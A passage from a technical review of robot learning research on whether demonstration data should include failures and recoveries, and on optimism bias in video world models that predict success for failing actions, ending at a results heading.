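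The uncut video could give a better answer, because a viewer could count the recoveries in each of the 48 successful runs. If 30 of those runs contained none, the robot would have succeeded in 50% of trials without retrying, and recoveries would account for the other 30 percentage points. Repeating this count for each round would show whether later policies made fewer mistakes, repaired more of them, or both.

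### Takeovers in other projects

*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of two-handed robots, started with policies trained on 20 hours of teleoperation across three long tasks. It found that further training on takeovers improved the policies more than further training on ordinary demonstrations did, which is evidence that the benefit of takeovers doesn't come only from adding more data.

*Recova* (2026) reports a larger gain, but without that control. Training on takeovers raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and also using separate recovery skills while the robot was working raised it to 87.5%. Those skills added 15 percentage points on both stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object blocks the remaining steps. They added 5 points on each of two tasks with mahjong tiles, where the robot already succeeded at least 80% of the time.

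Engineers still have to decide what to do with the robot's behaviour just before a takeover. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating it as expert behaviour. In that project, quadrupling the recovery data raised towel-folding success from 30% to 70%. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, describes gradually reducing the weight on the robot's actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

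The organisers of that competition had supplied only clean, successful folds, so the entrant used takeovers to add recoveries. The entrant concentrated on the hardest starting positions, but the final round was easier than expected. Some of that effort was wasted, because recoveries are useful only if the robot gets into similar trouble later.

In another shirt-folding project, consistent demonstrations seemed to matter more. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes a robot whose success rate rose from 40% to 90% after further training on 1,200 selected and newly recorded episodes. The team believed takeovers helped and had added them to both the original and the selected data, but never tested a robot trained without them.

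### Recoveries with the robot's actions attached

RaC gives good evidence that a policy benefits from seeing recoveries, but it uses the most favourable kind of data. Every example shows the robot's own arms and includes the exact commands that moved them, while a video of someone hanging a shirt at home has neither. In EgoRecovery, videos of human recoveries helped little until the researchers added robot recoveries.

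The takeovers also respond to the mistakes of a particular policy. Hu and colleagues chose them over staged failures because they expected people to invent mistakes that differ from the robot's, but they didn't compare the two methods. Existing video has the same disadvantage as staged failures because the people in it were repairing their own mistakes.

RaC's recordings could help separate these problems. Researchers could remove the commands from the recovery segments, use an inverse dynamics model to infer them again from the images, and retrain the policy. If most of the benefit remained, missing action labels would not be the main obstacle to learning recoveries from video. Researchers could then replace the robot's recoveries with videos of people freeing the same hanger from the same collar, to test whether the robot could still learn from recoveries performed by a human body.

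## Evidence that clean footage can be enough

RaC's training data left out the robot's mistakes but kept the human repairs. Arguably, the repairs could be left out too, because a policy can learn flaws from flawed demonstrations, and one trained on enough clean demonstrations may go wrong so rarely that it hardly needs to recover. Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for behaviour cloning that relies on the same idea.

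Clean demonstrations also produce high scores on some benchmarks. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) lists a 96.9% success rate for the robot-control model π0.5 on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 50 human demonstrations per task. But those trials begin from ordinary starts. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, also did well from ordinary starts but usually failed when it started from failures.

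### How cloning copies a mistake along with its repair

Behaviour cloning normally gives every recorded action the same weight. Suppose a builder starts 100 screws from nearly identical positions and 20 go in crooked, so she backs those out and drives them in again. A policy that copies her perfectly will learn the repair, but it will also start a fifth of its screws crooked.

Simpler policies can produce actions the demonstrator never took. Suppose one in five of her screws leans by 10 degrees and the rest are straight. A policy that outputs one angle and minimises the squared error will learn the average, so all its screws will lean by 2 degrees.

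Engineers can avoid both problems by giving each action a weight wₜ and maximising the sum of wₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ). Repairs and ordinary work get a weight of 1, and actions that cause a mistake get a lower weight, w. In the screw example, the share of crooked starts that the policy learns is:

20w / (80 + 20w)

This is 20% when w is 1, about 6% when w is 0.25, and zero when w is zero. The method requires a person or program to identify which actions caused the mistake. A tutorial maker who cuts a failed attempt also sets the weight of the mistake to zero, but sets the weight of the repair to zero as well.

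### Skilled and unskilled operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study known as robomimic, tested how much the demonstrator's skill matters. Six people teleoperated a simulated robot arm, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers grouped them as "better" (two experienced operators), "okay" (two adequate ones) and "worse" (two inexperienced ones). In one task the robot moved a drinks can into a small bin, and in another it fitted a square nut over a rod.

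The table shows success rates for plain behaviour cloning and for a version with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations.

| Training demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Nut, plain | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
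| 100 better and 100 okay | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones hurt plain cloning on both tasks, so an engineer using that policy would have been right to discard them. The same addition improved the policy with memory, and on the nut task the worse demonstrations helped it about as much as the okay ones did. Memory may help because a gripper hovering over a nut looks much the same before a first attempt as after a missed grasp, and only the preceding moments show which it is.

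Clean data still did better at equal size. The policy with memory reached 84.0% on the nut task with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, about ten points more than with either mixture. That operator was presumably also more consistent than four people with different habits, so the gap can't be attributed to mistakes alone.

Mandlekar and colleagues also built a dataset containing failures without repairs. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator put the can in the bin once and tossed it outside once. Plain cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time and the version with memory 70.0%. The researchers expected offline reinforcement learning to do better because it learns from recorded rewards, which distinguished the successes from the failures. Two such methods did worse despite having this signal, succeeding 44.7% and 6.0% of the time.

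### Consistent actions and varied situations

Two years later, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, tried to define what makes a set of demonstrations good. They start from covariate shift, and prove a limit on how far the policy's situations can drift from the expert's over a task of H steps:

drift ≤ (1/H) × Σ (H − t) × dₜ, for t from 0 to H − 1

Here dₜ is the average disagreement between the policy and the expert at step t, in the situations the policy itself reaches. Both drift and disagreement are KL divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. Early disagreements count most because their effects have the most time to build up.

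Footage of recoveries lowers dₜ if it covers states the policy reaches, but raises dₜ if it makes the demonstrator's actions harder to predict. Belkhale and colleagues therefore object to the common advice to collect the widest possible range of states. They recommend consistent actions, with variety that comes from the environment rather than the demonstrator.

Their best evidence comes from adding two kinds of noise to a scripted controller. System noise pushed the robot off course, and the controller responded correctly. Policy noise altered the controller's own actions, so the disturbed actions were recorded as if they were correct. The researchers matched the two kinds of noise so that the robot passed through the same range of situations under both.

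On the nut task, system noise improved the trained policy up to a point, after which the demonstrations were spread too thinly. Policy noise was only moderately worse with 200 demonstrations, because random errors tend to cancel out, but it was much worse with 50. DART avoids this problem by recording the action the person intended.

When a screw hits a knot in the wood and the builder then straightens it, the footage shows something like system noise, whereas a builder's repeated bad aim is policy noise. An editor is likely to cut both, so the policy loses a useful example in the first case and a harmful one in the second.

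Belkhale and colleagues then measured the robomimic demonstrations, with less tidy results. These are the figures for the nut task, using policies they trained themselves:

| Demonstrations | Success | Average length in steps | Variation in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from one skilled operator | 58% | 150 | 0.073 |
| 100 better | 36% | 190 | 0.062 |
| 100 okay | 12% | 250 | 0.099 |
| 100 worse | 2% | 350 | 0.061 |

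Longer demonstrations were associated with lower success, but the worse operators appeared as consistent as the better ones. The researchers suspect their measure missed differences in strategy, such as grasping the nut by different parts. Variety of states wasn't associated with success either. The evidence that consistency matters therefore comes more from the noise experiments than from this table, and a simple filter to remove "inconsistent" demonstrations might well have kept the worst ones.

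### How much more data can do

Several companies now report that robots keep improving as training data grows. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a power law linking the amount of pretraining data to later performance on tasks, so each doubling of the data brings about the same proportional improvement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that models with stronger pretraining also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings.

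According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna Robotics trained a model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of first-person human video. After further training on robot data, its combined score on 14 tasks was 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, respectively. The model never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with 1 million.

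Although these results are good evidence that scale helps, they are weak evidence that clean footage is enough, because a million hours of first-person video probably contains a great many slips and repairs. A collection ten times as large would contain roughly ten times as many. The key-turning robot might have benefited from seeing people miss the keyhole and try again.

Another approach is to learn more from each robot demonstration. Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) describes a policy that generates video of what should happen next, which a second model turns into robot actions. The company says the policy can learn tasks from relatively little data.

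A policy that needs little robot data may still need more than clean data. If the people recording the robot demonstrations sometimes fumbled a part and picked it up again, the policy could learn recoveries from them. EgoRecovery suggests that clean video and robot recoveries can work well together, since human success videos seemed to help policies recover from failed starts once the robot data included recoveries. Engineers could test how much a policy depends on such recoveries by removing them from the robot data, retraining the policy and starting it with a part already dropped.

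MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) reports a test at BMW in which the start-up mimic robotics trained a robot-control model on nearly 77 hours of industrial footage it had collected with wearable cameras. The robot had to pick foam covers from a bin and place them in a narrow row. After two hours of guided robot demonstrations, it completed the final stage of the task in 31 of 40 trials, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. The covers bend when lifted, so both the footage and the demonstrations may include small adjustments that a polished training film would lack.

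### The argument for keeping failed episodes

In *The Failure Data You're Throwing Away*, Label Studio argues that robotics teams should stop deleting failed episodes and instead record when each failure began, what kind it was, why it happened and what the robot should do next. Label Studio sells data-labelling software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, makes a similar recommendation. The survey finds that most robot datasets contain far more successes than failures, and that researchers often discard failures or label them only coarsely.

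Label Studio cites two papers that do show benefits from failures, though neither supports simply adding failed episodes to the demonstrations.

In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) collected 450 teleoperated attempts at plugging chargers into a power strip, of which 218 failed, and 240 attempts at packing a drawer. Their system, VINE, has a planner that compares possible sequences of steps and a separate policy that carries out the chosen one. The planner learns from both successes and failures to estimate the probability of reaching the goal before a failure, while the action policy learns only from successes.

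| Method | Failures used? | Plugs | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, a standard robot-control model | No | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| π0, told which episodes succeeded | Yes | 30.0% | 50.8% |
| VINE without failure data | No | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| VINE with failure data | Yes | 61.1% | 75.2% |

Labelled failures helped VINE's planner, but π0 did much worse when it was trained on them directly, even with the labels. VINE's gain didn't come from learning to recover, because Park and colleagues define failures as states that the robot can't leave, and the planner searches for a plan only once, before the robot moves. The planner could learn that pushing a can aside before packing the drawer usually works better than reaching past it, but not what to do after knocking the can over.

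Zheng and colleagues use failures to steer the movements themselves. They trained one action generator on successes and another on failures, both using the same network to interpret images and instructions. The robot's actions come from gradually refining random noise, and at each refinement step the system combines the two generators' predictions, s and f:

guided prediction = s − λf, where λ = α × (1 − cos(s, f))

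The constant α sets the overall strength. If both generators predict movement in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the failure generator has no influence. This is usually the right behavior at the start of a task, when successful and failed attempts both reach for the object. When the predictions diverge, λ grows and pushes the robot away from the failed movement.

The failures came from the robot's own attempts. Zheng and colleagues also used motion-planning software to correct some of them, which gave the success generator examples of recovery. Their results on two simulated tasks separate the two uses:

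| Training data | Lift a peg upright | Put a bowl on a plate and a spoon in the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 70.7% | 38.6% |
| With corrected failures | 80.0% | 45.3% |
| With raw failures to steer away from | 81.3% | 50.7% |
| With both | 90.7% | 56.7% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the peg in the first two rows, and those above are from its main results. With 150 trials per figure, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But the raw failures seem at least as useful as the corrected ones, so a labelled failure can be useful even when nobody shows the repair.

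On a real robot, turning on the steering raised the number of successful cube pickups from 25 to 46 out of 50 trials. Both results come from the same trained network, so luck in training can't explain the difference.

Adding corrected failures helped most when the objects or surroundings were new. On three such tasks, the policy trained only on successes succeeded 10.7% to 16.0% of the time, and adding corrected failures raised this to between 41.3% and 54.7%. But the corrections also enlarged the dataset, and the comparison didn't include a policy trained on the same number of extra successes.

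In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), researchers trained policies on 9 to 10 hours of additional data. Recoveries aimed at the policy's own failures were more effective than a similar amount of untargeted demonstrations. They tested each policy on 40 episodes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but more data alone doesn't explain it.

### When failures are worth keeping

The value of uncut footage depends on how often a policy would go wrong anyway. Suppose that a policy trained on clean data makes a mistake with probability m and can't repair it. Uncut, unlabelled data adds copied mistakes with probability c, but also teaches the policy to repair a share r of all its mistakes:

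- success with clean data: 1 − m
- success with uncut data: 1 − (m + c)(1 − r)

The uncut data is better when r is greater than c / (m + c). If m is 20% and c is 5%, the policy needs to repair more than one mistake in five. If more clean data has reduced m to 1%, the policy needs to repair more than five in six. Adding clean data therefore strengthens the case for clean footage, provided that the failures are unlabelled and the task is short.

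If training leaves out the mistakes and keeps the repairs, c is zero and any ability to repair helps. When m is 1%, the benefit is at most one percentage point for a single step, but it can be much larger over a long task.

| What the recording contains | Cloned without labels | With labels that the training method can use |
|---|---|---|
| A failure with no repair | Teaches the policy to fail, so it is better left out | Can help to choose plans or steer away from bad actions, but contains no repair to copy |
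| A failure followed by a repair | Helps only if the learned repairs outweigh the copied mistakes | Can teach the repair without the mistake |

Recent projects differ in where they separate mistakes from repairs. *Recova* logs failed segments but excludes them from the demonstrations, and it gives each repair its own instruction instead of the original task's. This way, the same instruction doesn't have to cover both ordinary work and recovery from mistakes.

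*WorldGuide* (2026) trims unlabelled failed episodes, keeping only two short sequences of actions after the failure begins. It found that robots often retry in long loops, which add repetitive data and can interfere with training. Retries are useful to copy if they eventually work, but training on many identical misses mostly teaches the policy to miss.

Selection can also help when a dataset already contains failures. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that adding failures can destabilise imitation learning, because failed and successful attempts follow different patterns of action. The researchers got better results by selecting failures that complemented the successes.

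Training on correct repairs can still hurt a policy if each repair is different. When the RoboCoEvo team had a separate software agent write a recovery program for every failed run, the data contained few recurring patterns, and training on it lowered the policy's performance score to 0.267. This fits Belkhale and colleagues' emphasis on consistency. It also suggests a risk in using uncut web video, where thousands of people fix crooked screws in their own ways and nobody has marked where the mistakes end.

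## Video prediction models that expect success

A world model has to predict the result of a proposed action, so a clip of a builder driving a screw in crooked can be a useful example for it, even though the clip is a bad example for a policy that copies actions. If every screw in the training videos goes in straight, the model has little chance to learn that a badly angled drill drives a screw in crooked.

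### What the predictions are for

A robot can use a world model to choose an action by proposing several, predicting the result of each, and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Engineers also use world models to test a policy without a robot, by letting the policy act inside the model and counting its predicted successes. They can train a policy inside the model by rewarding it for predicted successes. Some systems use predictions to repair a robot's failures.

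These uses work only if the model predicts different results for good and bad actions. Suppose a robot is choosing between a firm grip and a loose grip on a cup. If the model predicts that the cup will reach the shelf either way, the prediction doesn't help the robot choose. A policy trained inside the model would earn the same reward for both grips, so it would not learn to choose the firm one.

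Researchers call the tendency to predict success for failing actions optimism bias. Its effect on testing is easy to calculate. Let p be a policy's true success rate, h the share of its successful attempts that the model predicts will succeed, and b the share of its failed attempts that the model also predicts will succeed. Then:

predicted success rate = p × h + (1 − p) × b

If h is 100% and b is 80%, a policy that succeeds half the time appears to succeed 90% of the time, and one that succeeds 70% of the time appears to succeed 94% of the time. The model shrinks a real difference of 20 percentage points to 4. In general, it multiplies the difference between two policies' success rates by h − b. If h and b are equal, all policies look equally good, and if b is larger, the worse policy looks better.

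### How MiraBench measures optimism

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) tests for this bias by taking actions that complete a task and altering them so that they should fail. The benchmark changes a humanoid robot's commands in six ways.

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
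| Early release | Cut the hand commands to 2% while the robot carries the object | The object falls on the way |
| Carry slip | Run the hand commands ahead of the arm commands | The hand opens before it arrives |
| Contact oscillation | Add a wobble to both arms around the time of contact | The hand never gets a stable grasp |
| Wrist tilt | Turn both wrists by about 46 degrees | The hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
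| Overshoot | Enlarge the arm's approach by 30% | The hand goes past the object |

Some of the models take written instructions instead of commands. For these, the researchers described the problem in words, such as a robot trying to pick up an apple with only 0.1 newtons of force.

Each world model starts from the same image and generates one video for the original action and another for the altered one. Optimism bias is the share of failing actions for which the generated video shows success.

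The automatic score comes from a vision-language model, which compares the two videos at seven moments near the end and labels whether the object is in roughly the same place and state in both. The prediction counts as biased if the label is "same" at four or more of those moments. This method agreed with human labels on 87.8% of 294 examples. However, it detected only a third of the biased videos from Happy Horse, a commercial video generator, so Happy Horse's score is probably too favourable.

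The table shows results for some of the 12 model configurations. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion | 14% | 51.3% |
| The same, after training on humanoid robot data | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 18% | 87.2% |
| The same, after training on humanoid robot data | 92% | 87.2% |
| Wan2.1 | 58% | 12.8% |
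| Wan2.2 | 92% | 43.6% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 64.1% |

The extra robot data, mostly successes, made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at showing ordinary tasks but also increased its tendency to predict success. Yang and colleagues conclude that such training strengthens this tendency, though only the smaller of the two models showed the increase. The larger model's rate was already 87.2% and did not change.

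Wan2.1's low bias score is less impressive than it looks. In one example, the model couldn't show the robot completing even the unaltered task, so it had no success to repeat. The paper's human ratings don't settle how biased the model is, because the paper reports 3.4% in one place and 50% in another.

In the clearest example, a recorded video shows a robot reaching for a milk carton and failing to lift it. Wan2.2 received the opening image and an instruction that said the robot tries to lift the carton but fails. It generated a video in which the robot grasps the carton cleanly and lifts it. The objects looked right in all 16 frames checked, so a test of picture quality would not have detected the error.

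Wan2.2's developers trained it on internet-scale video with no robot manipulation data, which makes the example relevant to online footage. But the example is a single clip, and the model may simply have failed to follow the end of the instruction.

### Running the altered actions

MiraBench also assumes that its altered actions would fail, and the paper doesn't report carrying them out. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same six kinds of alteration to a robot arm's actions and ran the altered sequences in the LIBERO simulator. Of the 1,680 altered sequences in their main test, 1,196 still succeeded.

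Overshoot did especially little harm, causing only 8 failures in 56 attempts even at full strength. In MiraBench, human raters had judged 73% of the predictions for overshoot to be biased, a rate that only contact oscillation matched, but some of those predictions may have been right. The two projects used different robots and strengths, so the failure rate from one can't be used to correct the score from the other, but MiraBench probably overstates the bias somewhat.

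Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, uses executed actions to retrain an existing world model:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing.
2. Alter the actions from a chosen moment onwards, at several strengths, and leave the earlier actions unchanged.
3. Run each altered sequence from the same starting point, in a simulator or on a real robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
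4. Add both the failures and the surviving successes to the original training data.
5. Continue training the model with its original objective.

The main experiment used Cosmos Policy, a single network that chooses actions, predicts future images and scores how well the task is likely to go. A score above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. The experiment added 242 failures and 580 successes from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten simulated tasks, to 2,000 original records.

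The original records included 300 failures by the robot's own policy, yet the model gave high scores to most failing actions. A model can therefore overestimate success even when its dataset contains many failures.

### Separating success from failure

A low optimism score isn't enough to show that a model has improved, because a model that predicts failure every time has no optimism bias at all. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose that someone picks one successful action sequence and one failing sequence at random. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives the successful one a higher score, with ties counting as half:

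AUROC = P(success score > failure score) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

A model that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks successes above failures gets 1. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

The table compares CureWM with a model that received the same amount of extra training on the original data alone. In each cell, the second figure is for CureWM.

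| Task group | Successes rated as successes | Failures rated as successes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 69.0% → 62.0% | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 63.7% → 65.0% | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 42.6% → 40.6% | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.9% → 0.6% | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the original scores were no better than chance at distinguishing success from failure. After retraining, the model ranked the success higher about three times in four, and h − b in the earlier formula rose from about −11 points to +32. If two policies failed in the same ways as these test sequences, a real difference of 20 points between them would now appear as about 6 points, in the right direction.

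The 30.2% figure for failures rated as successes comes from the best of four training runs. The other three gave 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, and the average of all four is about 38%.

CureWM also rated more of the true successes as failures, with the share rising from 31% to 38%. Successes with a tilted wrist account for about 70% of the extra errors. The model seems to have learned to associate a tilted wrist with failure without learning well enough when the robot can still succeed.

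The gains on LIBERO-Goal came mainly from weak grips, early releases and wrist tilts, which each supplied between 56 and 67 training failures. The AUROC barely changed for the other three alterations, which each supplied between 7 and 32. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training, the model sometimes improved on it anyway, but for wrist tilts it did worse on one of the two test groups.

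Results improved on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object even though CureWM added no altered actions from those tasks. Results on LIBERO-10, which contains longer tasks, stayed near chance. The model's optimism rate there was only 2.5%, but it also rated over 99% of the successes as failures.

Most of the 484 test failures came from altered versions of demonstrations in the shared training data. Only 53 came from demonstrations the model had never seen. Optimism also fell on those 53, from 28.3% to 11.3%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

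The generated videos improved less than the scores. On the first part of the LIBERO-Goal test, the share of failing actions that got a success-like video fell from 55.8% to 45.0%, while the share that got a high score fell from 72.7% to 28.1%.

Results from a real robot arm were more encouraging for video. The test used Ctrl-World, a model that predicts only video, on a task in which the arm picks up and places a cup. It measured whether each predicted video ended closer to the recorded success or to the recorded failure. After training on successes alone, the model produced success-like videos for 27 of 30 failing actions. Retraining with CureWM reduced this to 10. Three people who didn't know which model had made each video judged 15 of these failing actions. They rated 8 of the videos as successes before the retraining and none afterwards. But retraining on the cup task didn't help the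 model predict failures at picking up cubes.

### Two outcomes from one starting point

Xu and colleagues also tested whether any new failures would have worked as well. They ran the robot's policy 8,000 times and collected 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failures from altered actions, with the same number from each task. Both models received the same original data, the same 580 successes and the same amount of training.

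| Failures added | Average score for failing actions | Average score for successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 fresh failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures from altered actions | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures mostly lowered the model's scores for all actions, including successful ones. The altered actions lowered its scores for failing actions and barely affected the rest.

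A likely reason is that the model can often predict a new failure without using the action. Suppose a robot drops a cup whenever the cup starts near the edge of the table. If the data contains only one action for each starting scene, the model can fit every example by learning that cups near the edge fall, without using the gripper's motion.

This shortcut fails if the data shows the same cup in the same place with two different actions, one successful and one not. A model that ignores the action has to give both attempts the same probability of success, q. Its total training loss on the two examples is:

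−log q − log(1 − q)

The lowest possible value is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, when q is one half. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero by predicting a high probability for one attempt and a low probability for the other. Training therefore rewards learning how the action changes the outcome.

Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, but they don't claim that it fully explains their results. About half of the fresh failures did have a recorded success from the same start, though the actions in the two runs differed from the first step onward. The fresh failures also differed in type and timing. The test used the same six kinds of alteration as the training, which gave the altered actions an advantage, so a test on fresh failures might have produced a smaller gap.

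Two further experiments support the method's other steps. Removing the 580 surviving successes from training left optimism at 43% to 49%, compared with 30% to 43% for the full method. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence as a failure, whatever its real outcome, optimism was 57.9% and the gap between successes and failures shrank from 0.282 to 0.103. Engineers who make artificial failures therefore need to check that the altered sequences really fail.

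### Better predictions without better control

CureWM didn't make Cosmos Policy a better robot controller. Across the four LIBERO groups, the original model succeeded 98.65% of the time on average, compared with 96.55% after CureWM and 96.80% after the same amount of ordinary training. LIBERO left little room for improvement, but the results weren't better on RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. Retraining on altered grasps reduced successful drawer openings from 28 out of 30 to 17.

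Part of the problem may be that the same network also chooses the robot's actions. When it trains on a failed attempt, it can learn to copy the failed movement, as in behaviour cloning. Turning off the action training for failed attempts raised drawer openings only to 20, but it restored performance on a door-closing task from 23 out of 30 to 30. It also removed almost three-quarters of the model's improvement in separating good actions from altered ones.

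CureWM also tested letting the robot propose several actions and choose the one with the highest predicted score, but this produced no clear benefit. So it has shown that engineers can make predictions less optimistic, but not yet that doing so makes a robot act better.

### Prophet: failures from a model tuned on successes

A world model can generate failures even if its final training data contains none. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, first trained Prophet, a world model from November 2025, on several large robot datasets, then tuned it only on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE dataset. When given actions that differed from those in the demonstrations, Prophet still generated plausible failures, such as a gripper that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it.

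Prophet may manage to predict failures because it follows commands closely. If the commands move a gripper to a point five centimetres short of a cup, an accurate video will show a miss even if the model was never trained on one. Predicting a slip is harder, because the gripper is in the right place and the outcome depends on force and friction. The earlier training may also have included some failures, since DROID, one of the datasets used, comes with thousands of attempts that its operators marked as unsuccessful.

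The paper illustrates these failures without counting how often a failing action leads to a failing video, but the way Zhang and colleagues used Prophet provides indirect evidence. They let a policy make a group of attempts inside Prophet, and a vision-language model scored each generated video as a success (1) or a failure (0). The policy then learned from each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

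Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every video showed success, every score would equal the average, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing about which actions work. However, practice in the version tuned on BRIDGE raised the success rate of one policy, π0.5, from 38.9% to 51.0% on four tasks in a separate simulator. After practice in a version tuned on the researchers' own robot data, the same policy improved from 52.1% to 82.1% on a real robot.

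Prophet must therefore have distinguished some good actions from bad ones. It could still predict success too often for other actions, and nobody has run Xu and colleagues' tests on it.

### From robot data to edited web video

These results suggest only that edited tutorials could produce the same bias as clean robot demonstrations, since both lack failures. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on robot data with the robot's commands attached. Web video has no such commands, and it also includes fail compilations and livestreams, which could teach a model what failure looks like.

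The Wan models provide the closest available test of web video's effect, since they learned from it without robot data. Wan2.2 showed optimism bias in 43.6% of cases, and WanX, a related model, in 53.8%. Their instructions described what was wrong with the action, which may have made the benchmark easier for them than for models given only altered commands. The benchmark also doesn't show how much of their training video was edited, or how a model trained on raw recordings would score.

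CureWM suggests that editing could do harm more specifically by separating failures from successes that began in nearly the same scene. When a builder drives a screw in crooked, backs it out and drives it in straight, a raw recording shows two actions with nearly the same starting point but different outcomes, similar to the pairs that helped Cosmos Policy. A tutorial might cut the first attempt, while a fail compilation might end with the crooked screw. A model trained on both videos might still never see the two outcomes follow from the same scene.

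The pairs of failed and successful attempts in raw recordings are imperfect, because the first attempt may widen the hole or mark the wall. Screen recordings would test the idea better, because a wrong formula can be undone without leaving damage. Researchers could train one world model on recordings that include both attempts and another on the same recordings with the failed attempts removed, then compare how well each predicts the result of a wrong formula.

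## Robots that correct their own failures with help from human video

A robot that can find recoveries by practising may not need recordings of them. The Minecraft agent practised for about 1.3 million games, but a real robot has to learn from far fewer attempts, any of which could break something.

Human video might help robots learn more from that practice. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help a robot work out what it should have done in its failed attempts. The method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), learns from video how actions change a scene and what progress looks like, then uses this to judge possible corrections. It doesn't need a video of anyone recovering from the same mistake.

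### Training before the first failure

DGAC trains three networks: a policy, a world model that predicts 30 steps ahead, and a value model that estimates how close a scene is to success.

All three start with about one million samples from HOI4D, Arti4D and EgoDex, which are research recordings of people handling objects, not edited internet videos. To make human and robot actions comparable, the researchers reduce each action to the wrist's position and angle and a number for how far the hand has closed.

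In an attempt that ends at time T, the value model learns to predict:

Vₜ = γ^(T − t) × r

Here r is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and γ is a number below 1. As an attempt nears its end, the value therefore approaches 1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails.

Chen and colleagues say that human videos underrepresent the failures a robot runs into, which could give the models an optimism bias. They therefore had a robot try simple actions, such as closing a drawer, for about three hours without teleoperation. It failed in 27% of about 400 attempts, and they trained the world model and value model on the results.

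For each task, the policy then learns from 25 teleoperated demonstrations. The robot makes 20 attempts, DGAC corrects the failures, all three networks train on the new data, and the cycle repeats once. People reset the scene and label each attempt as a success or failure, but they never show the robot how to correct a failure.

### Correcting one failed grasp

In one task, the robot has to put two socks in a drawer. Suppose that its gripper closes on the table just beside a sock. DGAC handles the failure as follows:

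1. A person labels the attempt as a failure, without marking where it went wrong.
2. Software takes a moment from the attempt, such as the gripper hovering beside the sock, and searches the robot's successful attempts for moments with a similar value. From these it picks the one that looks most alike. If even that one differs too much, DGAC doesn't correct the moment.
3. The policy proposes several movements that blend what it would do in the failed scene with what it would do in the successful one.
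4. The world model predicts where each movement would lead.
5. The value model scores the predicted scenes, and DGAC keeps the movement with the highest score.
6. This movement replaces the missed grasp in the training data. The policy trains on successes and corrected failures together, with a label on the 30% of examples that gain the most estimated progress. During later attempts, the policy always receives that label as an input, which steers it towards movements like the best examples.

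The blending in step 3 happens at each step as the policy refines random noise into a movement:

direction = d_failed + w × (d_success − d_failed)

The two d terms are the directions the policy would take in the failed and successful scenes, and w is a random number between 0.1 and 1. A small w keeps the movement close to what suits the current scene, and a large w makes it follow the successful example. The robot could miss again if it copied the successful movement exactly, because the sock may be lying somewhere else.

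DGAC probably favours corrections over recoveries because it chooses the highest value after only 30 steps. It would tend to reject a movement that temporarily loses progress, such as pulling the hanger back in RaC.

### Results on seven tasks

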